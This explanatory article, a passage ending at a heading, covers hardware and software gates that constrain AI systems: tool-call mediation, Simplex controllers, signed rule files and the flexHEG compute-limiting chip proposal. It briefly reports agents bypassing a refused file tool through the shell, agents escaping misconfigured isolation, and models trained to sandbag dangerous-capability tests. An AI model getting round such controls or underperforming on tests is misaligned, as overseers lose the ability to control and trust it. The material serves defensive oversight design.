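A command can change meaning even when nobody has altered it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, give an example from the program that AI agents use to operate GitHub, a site for storing code. When a request to create a repository leaves out the privacy setting, version 1.4 of the program creates a private repository and version 1.3 creates a public one. An agent that has read the description of version 1.4 can correctly leave the setting out. If the operator goes back to version 1.3 while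 the request waits for approval, the approved request produces a public repository. In a test with a hosted model and an artificial tool, all 12 requests that Kim and Kang held back during an update took on the new meaning.

Their remedy records which version of the tool the agent was using when it made the request. A newer or older version may take over only if the record already lists it and an analysis of its source code shows that the request would keep its permitted effects. A final check runs immediately before the effect. Kim and Kang tried this on six waiting requests, three of which had changed from private to public. The system completed the three harmless requests and blocked the other three, whereas a rule requiring the exact original version blocked all six. Six requests are enough to demonstrate the mechanism but too few to show much about how often the problem occurs.

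In the ion-trap system, the gate issues a single-use token for each approved call, valid only for that call with exactly those contents. The gate also stores its approval of each script that passes the simulator, so it doesn't have to simulate the script again, and these approvals don't expire. If an operator tightens a voltage limit, a script approved under the old limit can still run until the operator deletes the approval by hand. Wang and colleagues accepted this gap because simulating every script again after each change would slow down routine work.

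### One route to the actuator

None of this helps if the AI system can reach the motor another way. Li and colleagues tested three widely used coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that the access checks were in individual tools. When the file tool refused to write a file, the agent could write it through the command shell. They also compared agents with 116 mechanisms from operating-systems textbooks and judged 65 missing, most of them protections.

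Processors have hardware that can close routes around the gate. A processor runs programs at different privilege levels, and at the lower levels it blocks instructions that control devices or change access rights. A program at those levels has to call more privileged code to do these things, and designers can put the gate in that code. A memory management unit checks every address a program uses against a table that only privileged code can edit. Many devices appear to the processor as memory addresses, so leaving a motor's address out of the AI program's table cuts the program off from the motor. Network cards and graphics chips can also write to memory without going through the processor. They need a similar unit of their own, or an AI system that controls one of them could overwrite the gate.

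*Governed MCP* (2026) puts a gate for agents' tool calls in the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system. The gate mediated 43 of the 59 paths counted, which is not complete mediation, but such a count is useful because it shows developers where the holes are. The paper lists six system-call paths that still lacked a gate. *Governed MCP* also compares its gate with Guillotine, a 2025 proposal to isolate hostile AI agents with a hypervisor, a layer beneath the operating system that relies on special processor features. *Governed MCP* concludes that the hypervisor's boundary would be substantially harder to break.

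A gate is easier to reason about when it and the AI system run on separate machines. If the AI system runs on the hospital's server and the only wire to the motor comes from the gate, an inspector can trace that wire. The inspector also has to look for service ports, wireless links and a second power supply. The ion-trap laboratory left one dangerous device, the oven that supplies atoms to the trap, off the agent's network, so no mistake in the gate could switch it on. However, during the first deployment the laboratory kept a bypass for running code outside the gate, and it has to secure such a route as carefully as the gate itself. In 2026, AI agents under test reached real systems because their isolation was misconfigured.

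A more radical approach checks every instruction the processor executes. *Micro-Policies* (Azevedo de Amorim, Dénès and colleagues, 2015) uses a processor design that attaches a tag, such as "secret" or "from the network", to every word of data. Before each instruction takes effect, a rule receives the instruction's type and the tags on the instruction, its inputs and the program's current position. The rule either returns tags for the result or returns nothing, in which case the machine stops. To save time, the hardware caches the rule's recent outputs and calls trusted software only for new combinations of tags. The same tags keep other programs from changing the monitor's own code and data.

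A designer could use this for the pump by tagging the memory location that drives the motor as "motor" and letting only the gate's code tag a command as "approved". The rule for storing data would then allow a write to "motor" only if the value is "approved". This rule would apply to all other code on the processor, including the operating system. The designer would also have to prevent a program from storing an old approved command a second time. The ion-trap tokens work only once for the same reason. In hardware simulations, the tagging typically slowed programs by less than 10 percent, but it increased energy use by up to about 60 percent and the chip's area by 110 percent. The monitors come with machine-checked proofs.

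### Protecting the gate's code and rules

An attacker who cannot get around the gate may try to replace it. The usual defence is a digital signature. The developer's computer calculates a hash of the gate's code, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single byte, and signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, but only the private key can produce it. In secure boot, each program that runs at start-up verifies the signature of the next one before starting it, so changed code does not run.

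*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) builds an architecture on this idea, with a self-driving car as the example. The AI system runs on one computer and a controller on another, and only the controller is connected to the steering, motor and brakes. A rule enforcement module on the controller checks each command against written rules, then passes it on, replaces it with a permitted one, or returns an error. The start-up checks of the operating system and the module rely on a security chip. The rules are in a separate signed file, so traffic experts can change them without changing the code.

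To change a rule, an official plugs a USB key into a signing computer that is otherwise offline and switched off. The computer calculates the rule file's hash, and a chip in the key signs it without releasing the private key. The design can require signatures from several officials. The module verifies the signature before it loads the file. It also checks the version number so that an attacker can't reinstall an old file that has looser limits but a valid signature.

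*Governable AI* argues that even an AI system with infinite intelligence could not break this design if nobody attacks the hardware physically and the rules are adequate. That conclusion is too strong even under those assumptions. Signatures show that code was intact when it started, but intact code can contain errors that an attacker exploits while it runs. The controller uses Linux, which is far too large for the complete analysis that Anderson required, yet the paper treats an attack on the controller as blocked because the security chip checks it. The argument also assumes that an attacker would have to try every possible key. Nobody has proved that no faster method exists for the signature schemes the paper names, and a large enough quantum computer would break them. The formal proof assumes that the module applies its rules correctly and that the rules make every command acceptable,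 so it mainly adds that nobody has swapped the module or the rules.

Researchers built a prototype and tested its parts. In one experiment, the small language model GPT-4o-mini planned routes on grids with passable and impassable squares. The experiment used ten random maps of each size, each tested ten times.

| Grid | Success without the module | Success with the module |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 90% | 100% |
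| 5 × 5 | 70% | 100% |
| 7 × 7 | 10% | 100% |

When the model tried to leave the road, the module reported the violation and let it try again until it chose a permitted square. This feedback helped a weak planner on small maps, but the experiment shows little about hostile systems because nothing in it tried to defeat the module. The module also had a perfect map, which no car has. In other tests, Linux refused to run an altered copy of the module or read an altered rule file, and it stopped another program from opening the actuator's port. These were basic checks that standard security features work as intended. The published code for the last test recognises the port by its file name, so a program with full administrator rights could probably get past the block by creating a second name for the same device.

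A gate may also have to run on a computer that its users don't trust. It can then run inside a trusted execution environment, a region of a processor that other software, including the operating system, cannot read or modify. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), which uses such environments to protect the servers that relay requests to language models, explains how an outsider can check what runs inside. The processor computes a hash of the loaded program, called a measurement, and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The signed result is called an attestation. The hospital can send the pump a fresh random number that the attestation must include, so that an attacker cannot replay an old one. The hospital then compares the measurement with the one it expects.

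A match only identifies the program, so somebody also has to audit the source code and confirm that rebuilding it produces the same measurement. A trusted execution environment alone doesn't provide complete mediation. The surrounding computer could bypass the gate and send its own signal to the motor, unless the motor's driver accepts only commands that carry the gate's signature and a number it has not received before. The computer can also withhold the gate's messages. Physical attacks have broken some trusted execution environments.

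*ACLE-MCP* (2026) makes attestation part of the decision about each tool call. An agent needs a lease, which is a short-lived signed permission that names the tool, the operation and the allowed parameters. Just before execution, the gate checks the lease, the sender's identity and an appraisal of the attested software. The full prototype blocked all six kinds of misuse tested, including calls to the wrong tool and the reuse of an old permission. Versions with fewer checks blocked only some of them.

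### From relays to programmable gates

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, shows the danger of replacing a hardware gate with software. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries. The machine could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays, which it produced by firing a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each treatment. If the strong beam came on without the target in place, the patient received many times the intended dose.

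Software on the earlier Therac-6 and Therac-20 mainly made a hand-operated machine more convenient, according to Computing Cases' *System Safety*. The Therac-25 ran entirely under software control, and its makers removed many of the hardware interlocks, devices that cut the power when a condition fails. In lecture slides on the case, Feitelson traces the accidents to race conditions, errors that appear only with a particular timing, in reading the operator's input. These errors are closely related to the gap between check and use. The Therac-20 contained a similar error, but its independent interlocks shut off the beam, so users experienced the error as a nuisance.

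The Therac-25 lost a check that didn't share the software's mistakes. A switch that is wired into the strong beam's power supply and closes only when the turntable is in the X-ray position works whatever the program has calculated. *The Therac-25 Incidents* points out that the machine's first safety analysis did not include the software, and when problems began, investigators looked only at the hardware. *The Therac-25*, Leveson's retrospective thirty years later, says that where hardware backups still exist, software often controls them. An AI system could defeat such a backup through the same flaw that it used on the main controls.

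A relay interlock of this kind is easy to inspect and cannot be infected by a virus, but it handles only a few on-off conditions and cannot add up a day's doses. Safety controllers, the programmable computers that supervise industrial machinery, can use timers, measurements and running totals. They typically perform each check on two or more channels and shut the machine down if the channels disagree. Manufacturers design them to standards such as IEC 61508, which covers both random hardware failures and systematic software faults and assigns each safety function a required level of integrity (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). *From bits to atoms*, their survey of AI systems with physical bodies, recommends hardware safeguards of this sort because filters for harmful language cannot determine whether a movement is physically safe.

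A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. It can evaluate many conditions at once without an operating system. *On the Design of a Slow Control Interlock System* (Burtsev, Passaretti and colleagues, 2026) describes an FPGA interlock intended for a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner. The interlock compares sensor readings with fixed thresholds and raises a shutdown signal 25 nanoseconds after the last byte of a reading arrives, or after about 3 microseconds over the slowest connection. These times come from tests on a real chip with artificial readings. The interlock does not involve AI and receives no commands, but its independence from commands would be useful in the pump. An interlock with its own flow sensor could detect a worn part that delivers more of the drug than the firmware counts.

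*Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) proposes an FPGA layer between AI agents and machines such as drones. It would block an action unless the required approvals arrived within a time limit. The chip would read short labels supplied by software, such as the agent's identity, the topic and a confidence level, but would not analyse the action itself. A wrong label could therefore release a dangerous action even if every required approval arrived on time. *Toward a Modular Architecture for Embedded AI Agent Systems at the Edge* (2026) suggests a simpler layer for small devices, with fixed code that stops an agent from overheating a boiler or moving a robotic arm too far.

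| Design | What it can check | How its rule changes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay interlock | A few on-off conditions | Rewiring | Long industrial use |
| Safety controller | Measurements, timers, totals | New program | Long industrial use |
| FPGA interlock (Burtsev and colleagues) | Sensor readings against thresholds | New circuit configuration | Built; measured with artificial readings |
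| FPGA coordination layer (Borghoff and colleagues) | Approvals, deadlines and labels | New circuit configuration | Design only |
| Fixed check on small devices (*Toward a Modular Architecture*) | Each proposed action | New firmware | Concept only |
| Rule enforcement module (*Governable AI*) | Commands and sensor state | New signed rule file | Prototype; tested on simulated maps and Linux |
| Ion-trap gate (Wang and colleagues) | Simulated operations of a script | New settings from the operator | Built in software; used on real apparatus |
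| Tag-based monitor (*Micro-Policies*) | Every processor instruction | New tag rules | Machine-checked proofs; speed from simulation |

Designs that can hold richer rules are also easier for both owners and attackers to change. The hospital could therefore combine the firmware gate with a motor geared to the hourly limit, so that an attacker who controlled the firmware still could not exceed 240 mL in a day.

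### What happens after a block

If a monitor crashes, loses its connection or times out, a fail-open system lets the action through and a fail-closed system stops it. The ion-trap gate is fail-closed. If the computer running the simulator doesn't respond, the gate blocks the script and refers it to a person. For a laboratory experiment, the only consequence is a delay.

Stopping a running machine can be dangerous. Burtsev and colleagues note that shutting down an MRI scanner may be unsafe because its superconducting magnet can suddenly lose its helium. A patient who depends on a drug to keep up their blood pressure could die if the pump stops, whereas stopping an opioid painkiller is usually safer than continuing it. An AI system could harm the first patient without breaking any limit, either by sending commands that the gate must refuse or by sending none at all. *Hardware Mechanisms to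 Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) raises a related objection, that switching off entire AI chips would also interrupt other work on the same system.

The Simplex architecture deals with this by adding a second controller. A high-performance controller that nobody has verified, such as an AI system, normally runs the machine. A decision module monitors the state and hands control to a simpler, verified controller when necessary. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that the safe controller doesn't have to do the same job as the AI system. It might only bring a vehicle to a stop. Engineers first used the architecture to test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while they ran, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). *GURU* (2026), which applies the design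 to AI agents in engineering, credits it to a 2001 paper by Sha and mentions later uses in aircraft and spacecraft.

The handover must come early enough for the safe controller to succeed. Let $R$ be the set of states from which it can still keep the machine safe, and let $F(x,u)$ be all the states that the machine could reach before the next check if it is now in state $x$ and carries out command $u$. The decision module may allow $u$ only if

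$$F(x,u) \subseteq R.$$

Suppose a cart is moving towards a wall at its top speed of 2 metres per second, and its brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second. It needs 2 metres to stop, so a rule that only forbade touching the wall would act too late. If the decision module checks the distance ten times a second, the cart can travel another 0.2 metres between checks, so the module has to start braking as soon as it measures less than 2.2 metres left.

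The pump needs similar foresight if stopping is dangerous. Imagine that the safe controller gives a steady 1 mL per hour whenever the AI system has no valid command running. The gate then has to reserve enough of the daily allowance for it. With $h$ for the number of hours between the end of a command and midnight, the daily test becomes

$$V + r \cdot d + h \cdot 1 \le 100.$$

At two in the afternoon, with 85 mL delivered, a request for 10 mL per hour for one hour would leave nine hours to cover at the baseline rate. The total would be $85 + 10 + 9 = 104$ mL, so the gate must now block a command that passed the original test. A request for 5 mL per hour would bring the total to 99 mL and pass. The baseline rate must also be correct, since a wrong one could harm the patient even if the AI system sends no commands.

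Calculating $R$ is the difficult part. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that a Simplex system's success depends on a switching rule that is safe without giving up too much performance, and that this rule is limited by how well engineers can describe the region from which the safe controller can recover. If they estimate the region too cautiously, the rule takes control from the AI system when it was doing no harm, while too generous an estimate leaves the safe controller with a machine it cannot save. A filter that corrects individual commands avoids a full handover, but it can chatter, switching rapidly on and off near the limit.

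Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error, call such a filter a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) gives an algorithm that builds a shield from a formal specification and a simplified model of the environment. The shield overrides any action that would lead to a violation, and it needs no information about how the learner works. In the paper's experiments, shielded learners performed at least as well as unshielded ones and in most cases learned better. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes the ideal as minimal interference, where the shield intervenes only when a violation would otherwise become certain.

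An override still needs its own check. *Governable AI* gives the example of a rule that reduces any excessive steering angle to the maximum allowed at the car's speed. This prevents a skid, but if the AI system was swerving around a pedestrian, the reduced angle might steer the car into them. Ferrando's guarantee covers only allowing and blocking actions, and he notes that a replacement action requires a separate check.

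According to the 2017 paper, the main drawback of shielding is that it requires a model of which actions are unsafe in which states, at least roughly. A few lines of physics are enough for the cart, but a model of the patient would have to predict how this person will react to the drug over the next few hours, and any error in that prediction would carry over to the shield.

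## Chips that enforce rules on what AI systems compute

A gate in an infusion pump controls only that pump. The model that sends the commands can also run on other computers and act through other devices, most of which have no gate. Some researchers therefore want to put the gate on the chips that train and run AI models, where it could stop a computation before its result affects anything. Developers train the largest models on thousands of accelerators, chips specialised for AI arithmetic that only a few companies can supply.

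*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a gate, called a flexHEG. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work, and co-author David Dalrymple conceived the original idea. The main intended use is agreements between states. Two rival countries might each accept a limit on AI development if they could check that the other was keeping to it. But neither wants foreign inspectors to study its models, and there may be no third party that both would trust. A chip could do the checking instead if it could prove that a model took fewer than a stated number of operations and reveal nothing else.

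The owners of a flexHEG chip can set it up just to produce such proofs, or to also act as a reference monitor by refusing computations that break a rule.

### What each part observes and can refuse

The guarantee processor is a small computer next to the accelerator that checks whether the rules are being followed. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) list what it might observe: the accelerator's memory, instructions, network traffic, power use and built-in performance counters. If the processor can only take measurements, the most it can do is withhold a signed certificate of compliance. To stop a computation, it also needs control over something the accelerator cannot work without.

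The processor's design would be public so that rival states could inspect it and compare randomly chosen chips against it. Both checks are easier if the processor is small, as Anderson's third requirement demands. But Petrie and Aarne would also like it to recheck some of the accelerator's calculations, which would take about 1/192 of the computing power of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, a lot for a device that outsiders have to analyse completely.

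The secure enclosure surrounds both chips and detects physical intrusion. One design embeds a conducting mesh in the walls and measures its electrical resistance, which changes if somebody drills through. For proofs about past use, a tamper-evident enclosure, which only leaves traces for an inspector to find, is enough because a cheat who wants to stay hidden will avoid leaving them. But traces won't deter a state that has openly left the agreement. To enforce a rule about future use, the enclosure therefore has to disable the accelerator, for example by discharging capacitors into its circuits, before the attacker can remove the guarantee processor.

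The interlock puts the guarantee processor on the only path by which data and instructions reach the accelerator. This gives the processor complete mediation over the accelerator's inputs and outputs, and it can withhold either. It can also track data between accelerators, which helps distinguish large training runs from small ones because an individual accelerator does much the same matrix multiplications in both. Before a job starts, the operator declares which accelerators will exchange data. Each guarantee processor then encrypts its accelerator's output and gives the key only to the declared recipients. The design can also require an outside authority to approve the list, so the interlock could block a cluster that is too large.

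The interlock must handle data as fast as the chip transfers it. An Nvidia H100 accelerator exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes per second with its memory, 900 with neighbouring accelerators and 128 over its connection to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting these streams would take computing power equal to about 11, 3 and 0.5 percent of the chip's own, respectively.

One variant builds the interlock into the network interface controller (NIC), the component that connects a server to the rest of the data centre. One attraction is the lower cost at the network's edge. Amazon already uses such cards as a security boundary, and another manufacturer can replace a NIC without redesigning the accelerator. A NIC can block data passing between servers. It can also read the accelerator's memory, although a skilled attacker might falsify what it reads. However, in Nvidia's NVL72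 racks, 72 accelerators exchange data through separate switches without using the NICs. A gate in the NIC would miss that traffic, so the design would have to treat the whole rack as one machine or add gates to the switches.

### A limit on one training run

Suppose several states agree that no training run may use more than $10^{26}$ floating-point operations, the basic additions and multiplications of AI. A cluster of 20,000 accelerators that each perform $5 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second would reach the limit in $10^7$ seconds, or about 116 days. A single accelerator would need more than 6,000 years, so the chips have to share a count of their operations, because a limit that each chip applied only to its own work would never stop a run.

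In Petrie and Aarne's method, each accelerator restarts with empty memory, and its interlock opens a new session with a count of zero. The interlock keeps a log with one entry for every session whose work could have influenced the data now on its accelerator. Local work increases the accelerator's own entry. When the accelerator sends data, the interlock attaches the whole log, and the receiving interlock keeps the larger number for each session. Write $L_i(j)$ for the operations that interlock $i$ has recorded for session $j$, and $T$ for the limit. When data arrives from accelerator $k$, interlock $i$ computes

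$$L_i(j) \leftarrow \max\{L_i(j),\, L_k(j)\} \ \text{ for every } j, \qquad \text{and requires} \qquad \sum_j L_i(j) \le T.$$

The following example has two accelerators, A and B, and a limit of 5,000 operations. Each log gives A's work first and B's second.

| Event | Log at A | Log at B |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | 2,000 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| A sends its result to B | 2,000 + 0 | 2,000 + 0 |
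| B performs 1,000 operations | 2,000 + 0 | 2,000 + 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | 2,000 + 1,000 | 2,000 + 1,000 |
| A performs 1,500 more, B performs 1,200 more | 3,500 + 1,000 | 2,000 + 2,200 |
| B offers its new result to A | would be 3,500 + 2,200 | 2,000 + 2,200 |

A's interlock must refuse the last transfer because a model that combined the two results would have taken 5,700 operations, which is over the limit, although each result is within it at 4,500 and 4,200. The separate entries prevent double counting. With a single running total, A would have added B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 at the fourth step and reached 5,000, although the two had performed only 3,000 operations in total.

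If A's own work brings it to the limit, the interlock stops sending it instructions and data. A might finish what it has already received, but the interlock can keep the result from leaving. Like the pump's daily total, the limit is a safety property. The log is also manageable, since a million sessions would need about 30 megabytes and accelerators routinely send each other gigabytes.

There is also a gap between check and use here, because the log goes out before the data and the accelerator could keep computing while the data streams out. The interlock therefore adds an allowance for this extra work to the log, and stops the stream if the accelerator uses up that allowance.

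A developer could also try to hide earlier operations by saving a half-trained model, restarting the accelerators with their counts at zero, and loading the model as if it were ordinary training data. To prevent this, the interlock can require that any large amount of data without a log meet another condition. For example, an auditor must have inspected the data and signed its hash, or the hash must be at least three months old. With a three-month delay, a developer would need ten runs and more than two years of waiting to reach $10^{27}$ operations in steps of $10^{26}$.

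The least certain part is the count of each accelerator's own work, which Petrie and Aarne assume the interlock can get from performance counters, instructions or power use. The performance counters are inside the accelerator, which the other states may not trust. The developer could instead declare every operation, and the guarantee processor could repeat a random sample to check the answers. This would expose false declarations, but the guarantee processor would need another way to detect undeclared work, such as measuring power use.

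### Updates and licences

The states may later want to lower the limit. The guarantee processor accepts new rules only if at least $k$ of $n$ named parties, for example five of seven governments, have signed them. Minor changes could need fewer signatures than major ones, and an update can change who signs future updates.

An owner could decline to install a stricter rule, so the proposal uses licences that expire. The guarantee processor stops the accelerator when the licence runs out, and each new licence specifies the oldest version of the rules that may be used. Petrie and colleagues consider this the only reliable remote off-switch, because the owner controls which messages reach the chip and could block an order to stop. Licences don't require an internet connection. But with three-month licences, an owner can keep using the old rules for up to three months.

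Whoever issues the licences could shut down every chip by withholding them. A baseline ruleset would limit this power by always permitting some computations, such as work on small clusters or the use of approved models. Nobody could force owners to update the baseline, so a loophole in it might stay open for as long as the chips are in use.

### Operations as a stand-in for danger

The states in this example care about arithmetic only because they want to prevent models that could help someone build a weapon or that could escape human control. No chip can measure either property directly. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches a computer system for weaknesses. The computation may be the same whether the user plans to repair the weaknesses or exploit them.

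A compute limit uses a measurable quantity as a proxy for the dangerous one. The other proposed rules also rely on proxies. A cluster with a slow connection to the outside counts as too small to be dangerous, and a model with an official signature counts as safe, even though its dangers may be discovered only after it is signed.

The main argument for counting operations is that models trained with more computation are generally more capable. The count is also available during training, before anyone can use or steal the finished model, and a chip can report it without revealing how the model works. Regulators already use such counts. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations has high-impact capabilities, and therefore places stricter duties on its developer (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*).

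Testing the model itself would measure its dangerous skills more directly than counting the operations used to train it. A flexHEG could require tests at intervals during training and stop training once the model scored too high on dangerous skills. But for now, low test scores are much easier to fake than operation counts, because a developer can train a model to do badly on the tests. Petrie and colleagues regard designing tests that withstand this as a very difficult open problem.

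One argument against compute limits is that small computations can have large effects. Gomes cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which further training on ten examples, costing less than $0.20, compromised a model's safety training. Gomes lists compute caps on unverified chips among the defences against this kind of tampering, but any cap loose enough for ordinary work would also allow the tampering.

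Any fixed limit also becomes less effective as developers learn to get more from the same number of operations. Gomes points to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had to work around US restrictions on chip exports. In January 2025 it released a model that, by its own account, rivalled leading systems at a fraction of the cost. The states could lower the limit, but this would affect more harmless work and would not recall models that already exist. A limit on training also doesn't cover the computation a model uses to answer questions, and some developers have improved results by increasing that instead.

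A developer could also divide a large system into parts, as in a mixture of experts, where several networks each handle some of the inputs and a router chooses among them. If the experts exchange little data during training, each can stay under the limit, and the chips cannot detect that they belong together. Petrie and colleagues reply that smaller experts make a weaker system, so the states could lower the limit, and that regulators could look for many similar runs happening at once. They also doubt that combining or retraining models outside the controlled chips would improve them more than a tenfold increase in computation would. No experiments support these judgements.

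None of these methods requires anyone to break the gate. Petrie and Aarne's list of attacks includes errors in the rules, along with stolen keys and physical tampering. A compute limit is a defensible rule if the aim is to require other states' consent before anyone trains a model far larger than any existing one, but it does little to control what people do with the models that already exist.

### Prototypes and legislation

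In April 2025, flexHEG was mostly a design. One prototype measured an accelerator's power use in fine detail. Nvidia already sold accelerators with some of the encryption and attestation that flexHEG requires, but these features covered only jobs on a single server, and the accelerators lacked protection against sophisticated physical tampering.

Petrie and Aarne estimated that outside researchers could develop a working version, combining a tamper-evident enclosure with an interlock in the NIC, for $10 million to $100 million. If it proved easy to fit to existing machines, deployment could follow within two to four years. Building the parts into new accelerators would be more secure but slower. They expected the new chips to displace older ones in the most advanced AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer started work. Even a manufacturer that started in April 2025 would not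 reach that point before the end of 2028, but Petrie and Aarne thought that flexHEGs would probably need to be in use at scale by 2027.

US legislators have focused on the simpler question of where chips are. The Chip Security Act, a bill against smuggling to China, was introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a popular method, which developers have demonstrated on H100s. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip's reply proves its identity. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 20 milliseconds means the chip is at most 3,000 km away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer unless someone has copied its identity key to another machine.

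A House committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the congressional committee behind the bill listed location verification among its requirements. But ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the bill does not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off, and that it accepts some existing security practices. Both accounts may be right, because the bill's definition of location verification includes physical checks, according to a commentary in the Washington Examiner.

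The Senate bill is closer to flexHEG. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, it would require built-in location verification within 180 days, and then a study of tamper prevention and workload verification, which the government could later make compulsory. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act, but the White House had not endorsed it. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that Congress was still considering location trackers in early December. A location check would give manufacturers a reason to protect the chip's identity key, but it would not limit what the chip computes.

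### Security and political objections

Petrie and Aarne concede that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available. AI accelerators are also hard to seal, because a single chip may give off 1,200 watts of heat and because data centres have to repair them. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, many of them because of hardware faults. If nobody were allowed to open the enclosure, data centres would have to replace some hardware they could otherwise repair, unless the enclosure contained spare accelerators.

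Petrie and Aarne reply that the enclosure only has to make cheating more trouble than it is worth. This argument is more convincing for a compute limit than for keeping a model secret. A thief needs to open only one enclosure to steal a model, but a state that wants to exceed the limit may have to open thousands, and inspectors or informers could notice. A software flaw that can be exploited on every chip would remove this protection.

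A state could also hide a flaw in the gate's design and later use it to disable a rival's accelerators or corrupt their results. The proposed defences are a public design, random inspection of finished chips, and a vote on each decision among guarantee processors from three manufacturers.

Petrie and colleagues accept the political objection that a system able to restrict most of the world's AI computing would be open to abuse. To prevent such abuse, Dalrymple originally proposed that the chips enforce the rules without reporting to any authority, and that permanent rules limit what later rules could demand. He and his co-authors came to think this would be infeasible, at least at first, because permanent firmware would need formal definitions of terms like "backdoor" that were right from the beginning.

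Instead they suggest requiring several major states to approve every rule. That would protect states from each other, but it would do less for citizens whose governments agree on a harmful rule. Their other suggestion is to use the chips only for verification. They argue that this would give states no new coercive power, since a determined state can already carry out comprehensive surveillance. Verification could still make surveillance cheaper if a government ordered owners to hand over the reports.

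Petrie and colleagues also acknowledge that simpler methods, such as inspections and rewards for whistleblowers, might make flexHEGs unnecessary if states trust each other enough. The US Senate unanimously passed one such measure in May 2026, a bill to reward people who report chip smuggling, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Warner's office.

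A state that makes its own chips could break an agreement by producing accelerators without the gate, even if the gate itself were perfect. Petrie and colleagues use a simple model to argue that an agreement could survive this. It would be stable if the other states noticed quickly enough to keep the defector's chance of winning the race at 75 percent or less, and if the participants put the risk of catastrophe in a race at 10 percent or more and valued winning at less than about 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement. A rough calculation gives a similar boundary. If losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, racing is worth $0.75 \times 0.9 \times 1.5 \approx 1.01$, against 1 for the agreement. With the other values unchanged, a government that put the risk of catastrophe at 2 percent would do better to leave.

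## Proving that the gate matches its specification

A hospital that relies on a pump's gate, or a state that relies on the gates in a rival's chips, needs to know that the code applies the agreed rule in every case. Tests can't establish this, because even a small gate can receive more sequences of commands than anyone could try. A refinement proof covers every sequence. Researchers have completed such proofs for an operating-system kernel and, in 2026, for a small framework that runs AI agents.

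### Two machines and a relation

A refinement proof matches the steps of two machines. The abstract machine is the specification and describes what the system may do. The concrete machine describes what the code does with the data it stores.

Suppose a simpler infusion pump can only give one fixed dose at a time, and the rule permits one dose per calendar day. The abstract machine needs two states, "available" and "given".

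| Abstract state | Event | Permitted steps |
|---|---|---|
| available | command | deliver the dose and move to "given", or refuse and stay |
| given | command | refuse and stay |
| either | midnight | move to "available" |

The firmware stores two whole numbers instead of these words: today's day number $n$ and the day number $l$ of the last dose. When a command arrives, the firmware checks whether $l < n$. If so, it sets $l$ to $n$ and delivers the dose; otherwise it refuses. At midnight it adds 1 to $n$.

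A relation $R$ connects the two machines. It pairs "available" with all values where $l < n$, and "given" with all values where $l = n$. A new pump starts with $l = 0$ and $n = 1$, which matches "available". Write $s$ and $s'$ for the firmware's numbers before and after a step, and $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ for the abstract states. For every step that the firmware can take, the proof must show that

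$$(\sigma, s) \in R \;\text{ and }\; s \rightarrow s' \;\Longrightarrow\; \exists \sigma' : \; \sigma \rightarrow \sigma' \;\text{ and }\; (\sigma', s') \in R.$$

The two steps must also have the same visible effect, a dose or no dose. The pump has three cases:

1. A command arrives when $l < n$. The firmware delivers the dose and sets $l$ to $n$. The abstract machine is in "available", so it may deliver and move to "given", which matches $l = n$.
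2. A command arrives when $l = n$. The firmware refuses and changes nothing. The abstract machine is in "given", where it also refuses.
3. Midnight passes and $n$ goes up by 1. Because $l$ was at most $n$ before, it is now less than $n$, which matches the abstract machine's move to "available".

The machines match at the start and every step keeps them matched, so they match throughout a run of any length. The abstract machine can't deliver two doses without a midnight between them, so the firmware can't either.

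If the programmer had typed $l \le n$ by mistake, the firmware would deliver a dose in case 2. The proof would fail there, because the abstract machine has no such step from "given".

If someone typed $l \ne n$ instead of $l < n$, the proof would still succeed, because $l$ never exceeds $n$ in the model and the two tests therefore always agree. But the model assumes that the day number only goes up. If someone sets the clock back by a day just after a dose, $l$ is greater than $n$. The firmware with $l < n$ then refuses the next command, while the firmware with $l \ne n$ gives the patient a second dose.

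The table also permits a gate that refuses every command. To rule that out, the hospital would have to remove the option to refuse from the "available" state.

### The proof of the seL4 kernel

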